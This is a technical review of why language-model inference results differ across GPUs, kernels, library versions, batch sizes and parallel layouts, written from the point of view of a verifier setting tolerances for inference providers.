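AMD's equivalent of the tensor core is the matrix core. According to Khattak and colleagues, the MI100 adds four FP16 products or two BF16 products to the running total exactly, then rounds once to the nearest FP32 number. With FP32 inputs, it adds one product at a time. The MI100 therefore differs from NVIDIA's recent chips in how it groups products and how it rounds. An earlier paper reported that the MI100 keeps three extra binary digits during addition, but Khattak and colleagues found no limit on the extra digits in any of their tests.

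AMD GPU generations can also differ in how they handle the smallest FP16 numbers. Those below about 0.00006 are called subnormal and have fewer significant digits. The MI100 handles them correctly, but Khattak and colleagues found that the next generation, the MI210 and MI250, does not support them for FP16 inputs. A weight of 0.00005 would then contribute to the sum on one chip and count as zero on the other. Rounding errors partly cancel over a long sum, but this error always removes the contribution of small numbers. BF16 has a much wider range, so ordinary weights stay well above its subnormal range.

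As with NVIDIA's own generations, no software setting removes these differences, so a verifier with NVIDIA GPUs should expect an AMD provider to be in a different equivalence class. However, Khattak and colleagues tested only single products, so their results do not give the distance between hidden states after a whole forward pass. Schlögl and colleagues cite a study by Zhuang and colleagues that found differences in training performance across GPUs and Google's TPUs, but that does not give a verifier a tolerance for inference either.

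### Different kernels on one GPU

Changing only the kernel separates its effect from that of the hardware. Cankaya did this for matrix products by running a layer of Qwen 3 4B with cuBLAS and with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source collection of matrix kernels. On both an A100 and an H100, the two libraries gave bit-identical results for all three matrix products in the layer's feed-forward block on an 8,000-token text. On an L40 with the same text, one of the three products differed between the libraries in 37.6% of its BF16 outputs, typically by one or two units in the last place. This shows that cuBLAS adds in a different order on an L40 than on an A100 for the same operation.

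Shorter texts produced more differences. At 256 tokens on the L40, the matrix products at the start of the block differed in about 37% of outputs, even though their inputs were still identical. On the H100, one product differed in 0.47% of outputs at 256 tokens and in 37.9% at 100 tokens, where cuBLAS switched to nvjet, a proprietary family of kernels.

These percentages fall into two groups, one below 1% and one near 37%. Adding the same numbers in FP32 in a different order, then rounding once to BF16, could plausibly explain the 0.47% but could hardly change more than a third of the outputs. A likely explanation for the larger figures is that one of the kernels rounds its partial sums to BF16 before combining them, which PyTorch allows. If so, a verifier could reduce the discrepancy considerably by requiring FP32 for partial sums, without specifying the order of addition.

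Attention kernels differ in more than the order of addition. For one token, let $s_j$ be the score that attention gives to earlier token $j$, scaled for powers of two, and let $v_j$ be the vector stored for that token. The output is

$$o = \frac{\sum_j 2^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j 2^{s_j}}$$

The simplest implementation, called eager, computes all the scores, writes them to memory, turns them into weights and then adds up the weighted vectors. FlashAttention-2 processes the earlier tokens in blocks and never stores the full list of scores. It keeps the highest score so far, $m$, together with running values of the denominator, $\ell$, and the numerator, $O$. When a new block $B$ raises the highest score from $m$ to $m'$, it updates both:

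$$\ell \leftarrow 2^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_{j \in B} 2^{s_j - m'}, \qquad O \leftarrow 2^{m-m'}\,O + \sum_{j \in B} 2^{s_j - m'} v_j$$

At the end it divides $O$ by $\ell$. In exact arithmetic this gives the same answer as the eager method, but each update rounds its result, and the block size determines where the rounding happens.

Cankaya compared these two with SDPA, PyTorch's built-in attention function, on texts of 10,000 tokens. He produced a result on one type of GPU, replayed it on another type with a different implementation, and measured the distance between the two results. He then divided that distance by the distance caused by changing only the GPU, so a ratio of 1 means that changing the implementation adds no visible difference. The ratio was 10.5 in prefill and 5.0 in decode, so changing the attention implementation mattered far more than switching between an A100 and an H100.

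This is probably because the kernels round at different points. Eager attention in a 16-bit model normally stores the scores in 16 bits before it computes the exponentials, while FlashAttention-2 keeps them in FP32. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding an unscaled score in this range can shift it by up to 0.0625 and change its exponential by about 6%. Reordering FP32 additions has a smaller effect.

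Other kernel changes have no measurable effect on the same measure. Turning off the Marlin kernel for a model with 4-bit weights gave ratios of 0.99 and 0.95, so it did not measurably change the distance once the GPU had also changed. The same setting decided whether Cankaya's repeated runs matched exactly. A verifier therefore needs to know about Marlin when comparing bits, but can ignore it when allowing a tolerance for different GPUs.

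### Different inference engines

Inference engines differ in their kernels, in how they choose among them and in how they split long prompts. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup and recorded the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No" on three systems.

| Engine | Attention kernels | GPU | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 37.75% | 62.24% |
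| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 49.99% | 49.99% |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 56.22% | 43.78% |

Only the engine differs between the last two rows, and it moved the probability of "Yes" by six percentage points. That seems a lot for rounding, but the numbers behind the probabilities changed very little. The natural logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their scores. Here this gives −0.5, 0 and 0.25, almost exactly. Such round values suggest that the engines stored the final scores in BF16. If the scores lay between 16 and 32, changing the engine moved the difference by just two of the smallest steps that BF16 allows. (The question is also an unusually close call, and most tokens would show a much smaller change in probability.)

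Wimbauer and colleagues then tested whether they could use such differences to identify a system from its text alone. They combined four engines, six attention backends and three types of GPU into 30 working systems, sent nearly 7,000 prompts to each and trained a classifier on the answers. At temperature zero, the classifier always identified the engine, the attention backend and the GPU correctly, for all three models they tested. About 10 prompts were enough to identify the engine reliably, while the attention backend and the GPU took close to 100. At temperature 0.9, when the systems chose tokens partly at random, average accuracy fell to 76% for the engine, 58% for the GPU and 46% for the attention backend.

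The classifier had already seen all 30 systems, so to get a perfect score at temperature zero it only had to match a set of answers to one in its training data. The result still shows that each component leaves a stable pattern rather than random noise, so a verifier cannot expect the difference between two engines to average out to zero over many prompts.

Two engines may also disagree because one of them has a bug. *Ekka* (2026), a paper on diagnosing silent errors in language-model inference, examined 70 reported issues in which the software kept running but its output was wrong or inconsistent. Only about 19% came purely from floating-point precision. The others came from mistakes in the engine, in its version of the model, or in the kernels. The sample includes only problems that users noticed and reported, so it doesn't show how often bugs make two engines disagree. But a verifier who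 uses a second engine as a reference replica should first check that both are correct, or any bug will be included in the honest spread and widen the tolerance for everyone.

### Different library versions

A new library version can change every number in a forward pass or none of them. Cankaya measured relative errors of 1% to 5% on A100s between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1. Between 12.8 and 12.9, the hidden states and attention keys were bitwise identical in all 29 layers he sampled.

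The version number itself plays no part in the arithmetic. Suppose that version $v$ of a library picks kernel $k_v(g, s)$ for GPU type $g$ and an operation with shape $s$. If

$$k_v(g, s) = k_{v'}(g, s)$$

for every shape that occurs in the model, and the kernels contain the same instructions, then versions $v$ and $v'$ execute the same additions in the same order. The results must match, even if the new version contains hundreds of new kernels for other GPUs or other shapes. The reverse is not true, since two different kernels may still add in the same order, as the GTX 1650 and RTX 2070 did in their 16th convolution.

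NVIDIA's release notes fit this explanation. The notes for the 12.9 update of cuBLAS list no additions for the A100. Those for 12.0 list several changes that could affect kernel choice. These include new kernels for Hopper GPUs, which also altered the selection rules, and a correction to one operation on Ampere. Cankaya identifies these changes as the cause of the 1% to 5% error. The notes make this plausible, but a log of the kernels each version chose would be stronger evidence.

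A library update can also change a kernel's code without changing which kernel is used. Cankaya found that PyTorch versions differ in the order in which they add numbers during normalization. The compiler may turn a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction that rounds once instead of twice, so recompiling the same source code can give different results. The operating system can also affect results when a program computes mathematical functions on the CPU. Cankaya cites a note by the software company Red Hat about an exponential function whose results differ slightly between releases of its operating system. Small differences in firmware did not change his results.

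A specification can therefore be both too strict and too loose. One that requires CUDA 12.8 excludes an A100 with 12.9 that would have given the same bits, but it admits two machines with different PyTorch versions, whose results may not match. Agreement between 12.8 and 12.9 on an A100 also doesn't guarantee agreement on an H100, where the update may have changed which kernels are selected.

cuBLAS has an interface that reports which kernel it would use for a given matrix product, and Cankaya used it to build a catalogue for each type of GPU. Listing the shapes for a particular model takes minutes. A verifier could build such a catalogue before and after an update and compare the two to see which products need a new measurement. Even if no entry changed, the verifier would still need a test run, because the catalogue does not cover attention, normalization or changes inside a kernel.

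## Changing the batch size or the parallel layout

A provider can keep the same GPUs and libraries for months, but its batch size may change with every token because inference servers add new requests and remove finished ones between steps. Providers also change how they split a model across GPUs, though less often. Either change can alter the order in which a kernel adds numbers.

### How the batch size changes a sum

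To multiply two matrices, a kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to one of the GPU's cores. In an example from Thinking Machines, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers is cut into tiles of 128 by 128, which makes only 64 tiles. The SXM version of the H100 has 132 cores, so more than half of them would sit idle. To use them, the library can split each sum across several cores, a method known as split-K. A larger batch adds rows to the matrix, which means more tiles. Once there are enough tiles to keep the cores busy, there is no reason to split the sums.

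*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers on a GPU with two cores. If the batch holds one request, each core adds two of the numbers, and the kernel then adds the two sums. If the batch holds four requests, each core handles whole requests, adding each request's four numbers one after another. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits, so numbers from 1,000 to 9,990 must be multiples of 10. The numbers to add are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and their exact sum is 1,012.

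| Batch size | Order of addition | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a + b) + (c + d) | 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000; 4 + 4 = 8; 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 4 | ((a + b) + c) + d | 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, three times in a row | 1,000 |

Batch size also affects which instructions a kernel uses and how it splits up attention. A tensor-core instruction built for large tiles wastes most of its work on a small batch, and according to Thinking Machines, the fastest kernels for a single request usually don't use tensor cores. Attention kernels run short of parallel work during decode, when each request contributes only one new token. With few requests, they may split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250, process the groups on different cores and combine the results. With more requests, fewer groups are enough.

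Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplying the first row alone. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669.25. This difference is small relative to the products being added, which are as large as a million and mostly cancel. Their absolute values add up to about two billion, so the difference is less than one millionth of that total.

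Let $F_n(X)_i$ be the result for request $i$ in a batch $X$ of $n$ requests. A kernel is batch-invariant if

$$F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$$

whenever request $i$ in $X$ is the same as request $j$ in $X'$, for any batch sizes $n$ and $m$. Most standard kernels fail this test but pass a weaker one: they are position-invariant, which means that a request gets the same result anywhere in a batch of fixed shape. Zhao and colleagues and *LLM-42* classify the common operations in much the same way. The row on stream-K, which splits the sums differently for different tiles, comes from Thinking Machines.

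| Operation | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product (cuBLAS) | no | yes |
| Matrix product (stream-K) | no | no |
| Normalization (standard RMSNorm kernel) | no | yes |
| Attention, earlier tokens split among cores | no | no |
| Attention, no split | yes | yes |
| AllReduce in a ring | no | no |
| AllReduce in a fixed tree | yes | yes |

### Which batch sizes give the same result

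Cankaya, who saw no effect from the text of the other requests in a batch, also varied the number of those requests and compared the results for the first request. The results usually changed with the batch size, but some batch sizes formed groups that gave identical results. In decode, for example, batch sizes 4 and 5 sometimes matched. The groups were the same for all prompts of a given length and became rarer as the length increased.

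In decode, the matrices have one row per request. Kernels process rows in blocks of certain sizes, so two neighbouring batch sizes can use the same kernel and add numbers in the same order. Padding could have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues describe how an engine may add a dummy token to a batch of 31 so that it can reuse a sequence of kernel launches it recorded for 32. Operations whose shape depends only on the batch size would then run identically for both. In attention, longer texts mean more earlier tokens to sum over, and so more opportunities to split the work differently.

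In prefill, the number of rows is the batch size times the prompt length. Going from one 100-token prompt to two increases the matrix from 100 rows to 200, which may well change the kernel. With 5,000-token prompts, the same change increases it from 5,000 rows to 10,000, and both sizes are large enough to keep the GPU busy without splitting any sums. This fits Cankaya's measurements. As prompts got longer, the differences disappeared at larger batch sizes first, and above about 4,000 tokens the batch size had no effect.

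Cankaya's earlier post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, lists prefill as invariant to batch size without mentioning prompt length. If those tests used prompts of around 10,000 tokens, as most of his later ones did, they would have missed the effect. Many real prompts are much shorter. According to *LLM-42*, the median prompt has 136 tokens in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and 6,435 in a set of scientific papers. A verifier might be able to ignore the prefill batch size for most of the papers, but not for the conversations. The 4,000-token threshold depends on how the library chooses kernels, so it could change with a new GPU or library version.

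The shape of the computation can depend on more than the number of requests. Many engines cut long prompts into chunks and process them alongside other requests' decode steps. Cankaya writes that the provider must then also record which requests were in prefill and how long each sequence was.

Processing a prompt in parts can change the result of a sum. Thinking Machines describes an attention kernel that processes earlier tokens in blocks of 32, so a text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If the engine has already stored 80 of those tokens and is now processing the other 48, a kernel that handles stored and new tokens separately needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. It then adds five partial results instead of four for the same text.

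### How far the numbers move

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports how often batch size changes the top-scoring token. The experiment ran a small FP16 model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on fixed texts, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. Running the sequences one at a time again changed nothing. All 62 changes happened where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions.

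For scores between 16 and 32, neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.016 apart, so a gap of 0.05 is roughly three steps. BF16 steps are eight times as large, so we expect changes across wider gaps. Larger models may also differ more, since the same paper cites earlier work that found rates of 0.3% to 1.3%.

A change rate of 0.19% per token is enough to alter many long answers. If the changes were independent, about 62% of 512-token answers would contain at least one. *LLM-42* describes a test on Llama 3.1 8B in which researchers generated 350 answers of 512 tokens one at a time, then again on a busy server with changing batch sizes. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

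Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured changes in token probabilities rather than in text. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16, using one accelerator at a time from among Nvidia's A100, RTX A6000 and H200 and Huawei's Ascend 910. The batch sizes were 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each batch contained one of ten test questions, and randomly chosen questions filled the rest. The team ran each configuration 50 times and tracked the ten likeliest tokens at every step until any run chose a different token. For each token they recorded the range, which is its highest probability in the 50 runs minus its lowest.

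About 90% of the ranges were below 0.01%, and roughly 1% reached 5%. The first figure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because about 90% of the tracked tokens had probabilities below 0.1 and many had almost no chance of being chosen. Tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied far more than those near 0 or 1.

The scores behind the probabilities moved by similar amounts everywhere. With only two candidate tokens, the probability $p$ of the first depends on the difference $z$ between their scores, and a small change $\Delta z$ shifts it by

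$$\Delta p \approx p\,(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

If rounding changes the score $z$ by 0.125, a probability of 50% moves by about 3.1 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about 0.12. Scores are therefore easier to compare than probabilities, for which a single tolerance would be too strict for predictions near 50% or too loose for confident ones.

The ranges increased with batch size. They were similar for all four models, for versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and on all four accelerators. Fu and colleagues measured the spread on each accelerator separately, so the ranges don't show how closely the accelerators agreed with each other. A verifier with an A100 therefore can't use them as a tolerance for results from an H200.

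Fu and colleagues' results also appear to conflict with Cankaya's. They found variation while the number of requests stayed the same, whereas he found none when he changed only the text of the other requests in the batch. The most likely explanation is that random questions differ in length and their answers end at different times, so the shape of the computation changed even though the nominal batch size did not. Fu and colleagues instead suggest memory contention and differences in parallel execution. Running exactly the same batch twice would help to decide between these explanations.

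### Splitting a model over several GPUs

Pipeline parallelism only copies finished numbers between GPUs, so it left Cankaya's results unchanged. Data parallelism gives each GPU a full copy of the model and a share of the requests. Adding or removing copies therefore has the same effect as changing the batch size, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*.

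Tensor parallelism divides the matrix products themselves, in one of two ways. Write $X$ for the inputs, $W$ for the weights and $C$ for the number of GPUs. In a column-parallel product, each GPU computes some of the outputs in full:

$$XW = [\,XW_1,\; XW_2,\; \dots,\; XW_C\,]$$

No sum crosses from one GPU to another, so the number of GPUs need not affect the result. (It still can if the narrower matrices lead the library to choose another kernel.) In a row-parallel product, each GPU computes a part of every output, and AllReduce adds the parts:

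$$XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i W_i$$

The number of GPUs determines where the sum in a row-parallel matrix product is split. In each layer, the attention block and the feed-forward block normally both end with such a product. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so it adds partial sums across GPUs 64 times in one forward pass.

Zhang and colleagues ran models on mathematics problems using one, two, four and eight L40S GPUs, with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They fixed the random seeds and counted how many different texts the twelve configurations produced for each problem. The largest model didn't fit on one GPU, so it had only nine configurations. They then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, and again with kernels that also fix the order of addition across GPUs. The table gives the average counts for problems from the AIME 2024 contest.

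| Model | Configurations | Standard kernels | Batch-invariant kernels | Order also fixed across GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.87 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.97 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 9.60 | 7.20 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 9.00 | 6.90 | 1 |

With standard kernels, nearly every configuration produced a different text. With batch-invariant kernels, there were still nearly eight different texts. There would have been at most four, one for each number of GPUs, if these kernels had completely removed the effect of batch size. Zhang and colleagues report that batch size no longer affected the text on one or two GPUs but still did on four and eight.

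The way AllReduce adds numbers probably explains this. In its ring version, the GPUs cut the data into chunks and start the sum for each chunk at a different GPU. The batch size and a request's position in the batch determine which chunk its numbers fall into. On two GPUs the starting point makes no difference, because there is only one addition and $a + b$ always equals $b + a$. On four or eight, the order can change the rounding. This would give at most one text each for one and two GPUs and three each for four and eight, or eight different texts in total. For Qwen3-32B the maximum would be seven. The measured averages are just below these limits.

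Cankaya always examined the first request in the batch, so his tests could not show whether a request's position in the batch affects the result. His list of what a provider has to record includes the batch size and the parallel layout but not the position. A provider that uses ring AllReduce on more than two GPUs may need to record the position too.

Zhang and colleagues fix the order of addition across GPUs by adding the partial sums in a tree. With eight partial sums, they add neighbouring pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two. One GPU can do all of this, or four GPUs can each add one pair and share the remaining additions. The additions are the same in both cases, so the results match in every bit.

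### Mixture-of-experts models

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router scores the sub-networks, or experts, and picks the highest-scoring few for each token. If two experts are almost tied for the last place, a rounding difference can swap them. Let $g$ be the weight that the layer gives to the last expert it picks. Swapping expert 4 for expert 5 changes the layer's output by about

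$$g\,\bigl(E_5(x) - E_4(x)\bigr)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. This jump does not shrink when the rounding error does. More precise arithmetic makes swaps rarer, but not smaller.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in the inference engine SGLang, then processed the same tokens in the training framework Megatron. About 10% of the routing decisions differed between the two, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

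They also compared the probabilities that the two systems gave to each token, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. When Ma and colleagues made Megatron use the experts that SGLang had chosen, the mixture-of-experts model's divergence fell to 0.00075, so most of the extra discrepancy came from routing. A verifier could use the same method if the provider recorded its routing decisions, but would have to check that the router ranked the recorded experts near the top. Otherwise, the provider could choose any experts it liked.

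These figures compare two different software systems, so they don't show how many experts change when only the batch size does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that other requests in a batch can change the text that mixture-of-experts models produce, but the experiment did not log which experts the models used, so routing is only a plausible cause. The same paper did log them when comparing BF16 weights with 4-bit AWQ weights, and found that the top-scoring expert changed in about 31% of cases. The router's own weights stayed in higher precision, which shows that differences in earlier layers are enough to redirect tokens. But compressing weights causes much larger errors than changing the order of addition, so the 31% figure can't be used to estimate the effect of batch size.

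The effects of these changes accumulate over a training run. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts models trained with different parallel layouts. The models performed equally well, but they differed about 80% as much as models trained from different random seeds, and most of their routing decisions were different. Changing the layout 10% of the way through training altered the final model far more than changing it at 84%. A dense model with the same number of active parameters was much less affected by layout changes.

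Some mixture-of-experts models are an exception to the rule that the text of the other inputs in a batch doesn't affect a result. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a design in which each expert processes only a fixed number of tokens per batch. If an expert has room for 25 tokens and 30 are sent to it, it leaves out five, and which five depends on all the others. Another input's text can then change a result by much more than rounding does.

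A milder form of this could occur even without a limit. According to Cankaya, the Transformers library processes the experts one after another, and each expert multiplies only the tokens sent to it. The other texts in the batch therefore affect how many rows each expert's matrix has, and might affect which kernel the library picks. Cankaya saw no such effect, but a cautious verifier would ask for the whole batch, which he mentions as an alternative to logging the batch size.

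### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines' 1,000 identical answers suggest that fixing the order of addition removes these differences. Zhao and colleagues tested this more cleanly by keeping most of the standard kernels. They processed each prompt alone and padded every decode batch to the same size, so the kernels always received the same shapes. They also turned off the splitting in decode attention and used a fixed order for AllReduce. In their tests, the outputs were then identical regardless of which other requests were running.

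Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the shape of the input. Thinking Machines needed 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B. *LLM-42* reports that SGLang lost 24% to 36% of its throughput in deterministic mode. Zhao and colleagues found that one decode step with 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4, compared with 32.6 for their padding method. Zhang and colleagues tested batch-invariant kernels combined with tree addition on four GPUs and found that response times increased by 22% to 63%.

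*LLM-42* avoids much of this slowdown by generating tokens with standard kernels and then replaying them in windows of fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last one that matched. When one request out of eleven needed a reproducible answer, the server produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 without checks and 415 when the whole batch used batch-invariant kernels.

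This overhead may fall as developers improve the kernels. Cankaya cites a technical report in which DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels in its V4 models. He also points out that such kernels make the output independent of the batch size, so a verifier can't use the output to detect a provider who secretly added requests to the batch.

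## Which factors account for most of the discrepancy

Any part of a setup can change the result, so a verifier who can control only some parts needs to know which matter most. The two common ways to find out can give completely different answers. One is to change a single factor, such as the batch size, keep everything else fixed and record how far the result moves. The other is to run every combination of settings and calculate how much of the total variance each factor explains.

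### A factor that always matters and explains nothing

Suppose a model has a single output, and a verifier runs it on two types of GPU at two batch sizes.

| | Batch size 8 | Batch size 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| GPU B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the overall mean of 3, which is (9 + 1 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 5. The averages for the two GPUs are 1 and 5. Each lies 2 away from the mean, so GPU type contributes 4 to the variance, or 80%. The averages for the two batch sizes are both 3, so batch size contributes nothing. The remaining 20% is an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the setting of the other:

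$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{GPU}} + V_{\text{batch}} + V_{\text{interaction}} = 4 + 0 + 1$$

Yet changing the batch size always moves the output by 2, up on GPU A and down on GPU B, so the two effects cancel in the averages. A verifier who started from GPU A and batch size 16 and changed one factor at a time would conclude that GPU type and batch size matter equally, because either change moves the output by 2.

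A verifier usually wants to know how much variance remains after the specification fixes one factor. If it fixes the GPU type, the remaining variance is 1 for either GPU. If it fixes only the batch size, the remaining variance depends on which size it sets. At batch size 16 the two GPUs give 2 and 4, with a variance of 1, but at batch size 8 they give 0 and 6, with a variance of 9.

The shares also depend on how the provider divides its work. With the same four outputs, if the provider does 90% of its work on GPU A and splits its work evenly between the two batch sizes, GPU type explains 59% of the variance, batch size 26% and the interaction 15%. A figure such as "GPU type explains 80% of the variance" therefore applies only to a particular mix of setups.

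This calculation also works for hidden states, which contain thousands of numbers. The verifier repeats it for each number separately and adds up the variances. The total is the average squared L2 distance from the mean result.

### Twelve setups in three number formats

The most detailed measurements come from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (previously titled *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, give shorter answers. They tested the models on the AIME 2024 contest, the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, and LiveCodeBench programming problems at three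 levels of difficulty.

Each model ran in twelve setups, which combined two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). All twelve setups used greedy decoding and were run in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the share of MATH500 problems on which the twelve answers did not all match, with the average token position of the first difference in brackets.

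| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.6% (token 65) | 86.0% (token 395) | 5.8% (token 1,826) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% (token 77) | 87.8% (token 463) | 6.0% (token 1,855) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% (token 104) | 37.6% (token 268) | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% (token 38) | 36.0% (token 285) | 9.2% (token 1,510) |

The paper's main text gives different figures for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, over 90% in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32. The 2.2% may come from a smaller set of setups. Either way, FP32 removes most but not all of the divergence.

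Accuracy varied most on AIME. On the six A100 setups, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in BF16, but 13 on every setup in FP32. The five-problem gap in BF16 is almost 17 percentage points, well above the standard deviation of about 9 points across all twelve setups.

The three formats also differ in how much the probabilities vary. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the standard deviation of the top token's probability was about 0.38 percentage points in BF16 and 0.05 in FP16. Across the four models on this task, the standard deviation in BF16 was 7.1 to 8.4 times that in FP16. FP16's rounding steps are one-eighth the size of BF16's, so the probabilities vary nearly in proportion to step size.

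Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the discrepancy comes from storing the weights in BF16 or from computing in it. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. Fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and the model needed 34% less memory than in full FP32. The discrepancy comes from rounding during the computation, because different setups round different sums. Rounding the stored weights doesn't add to it, since every setup starts from the same rounded weights.

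The experiment compared BF16 runs only with other BF16 runs and FP32 runs only with other FP32 runs, so number format never differed within a comparison. The format scales the effects of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. If a specification requires BF16, the provider and verifier will use the same format, but their honest runs will differ much more than if it required FP32.

The project page lists more hardware than the paper: A100, H100 and L40S GPUs, in groups of one, two, four or eight. With three batch sizes, all combinations would make 36 setups. But the page has no table of results for the added setups and no tolerance for the H100. Its headline figures match those for the original twelve setups.

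### Spread within a setting and the effect of a factor

Yuan and colleagues also compared the factors. They report that the top token's probability varies more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on A100s than on L40S's. (The pattern for GPU count held on L40S's but often reversed on A100s.)

The figure for "A100" is the standard deviation across the six A100 setups, which differ in GPU count and batch size. It measures how much those factors matter on an A100, not how much results differ between an A100 and an L40S. In the two-by-two example, the same method would give a standard deviation of 1 for both GPU A and GPU B. A reader might conclude that the choice of GPU makes no difference, although it explains 80% of the variance.

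The tables do show something about each factor's effect if we look at what varies instead of what stays fixed. For example, the figures for two L40S's and for four L40S's each cover three setups that differ only in batch size. The table below groups the BF16 results on MATH500 by what varies. Each number is a standard deviation of the top token's probability, in percentage points, averaged over the settings of the factors that stayed fixed.

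| Model | Only batch size varies | GPU type and count vary | GPU count and batch size vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Changing only the batch size produced 81% to 90% as much spread as changing both the type and number of GPUs, so batch size had a substantial effect in these tests. Its share of the variance could still be anywhere from small to large, because its effects could cancel when averaged over the GPUs, as in the two-by-two example.

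The columns may be so similar for the same reason as the distances between Cankaya's four classes of GPU. In this simple model, the rounding errors of any two setups have the same size $\rho$ but are otherwise unrelated, so the distance between the results is about

$$\sqrt{\rho^2 + \rho^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\rho$$

regardless of whether the setups differ in one factor or in three. Changing anything at all replaces one set of rounding errors with another.

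Under this model, no single factor would explain most of the variance. Twelve setups allow eleven independent comparisons: one for GPU type, one for GPU count, two for the three batch sizes and seven for interactions. Each comparison would explain an equal share of the variance on average, so GPU type and GPU count would explain 9% each, batch size 18% and interactions 64%. Batch size would explain more than GPU type only because the experiment used three batch sizes and two GPU types.

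The model doesn't fully explain the figures in the first column. They are 10% to 19% lower than those in the other two, whereas standard deviations from three results tend to be only 4% to 7% lower than those from four or six. Changing the GPUs therefore seems to add variation beyond a fresh set of rounding errors. Yuan and colleagues ran all twelve combinations, so they could calculate each factor's actual share from the probabilities of individual tokens, using only the tokens before the answers diverged.

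### A score for comparing factors

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published a measure called Factor Variance Attribution, which sounds useful to a verifier, in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*. They studied diffusion language models, which generate text over several denoising steps instead of one token after another. They varied both system factors (batch size, GPU type and number format) and settings of the diffusion method, such as the number of steps.

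For each setting $j$ of factor $i$, they calculate a score $x_{ij}$ for how much the model's predictions vary. They then compare the variance of these scores between factors with the variance within each factor:

$$\mathrm{FVA} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An FVA near 1 means that instability depends mainly on which factor someone changes, and an FVA near 0 means that it depends mainly on the setting they choose. If the scores were 0.02 for every GPU type, 0.10 for every batch size and 0.30 for every number format, FVA would equal 1. It would still equal 1 if the scores for GPU type and number format were swapped, provided each factor had the same number of settings. A verifier therefore can't use FVA to identify which factor is responsible for the discrepancy.

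The accuracy figures from the same experiments are more useful. The table gives the standard deviation of the LLaDA model's accuracy, in percentage points, as each factor changed. PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests.

| Factor | PIQA | WinoGrande | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1.52 | 1.48 | 0.82 |
| GPU type | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
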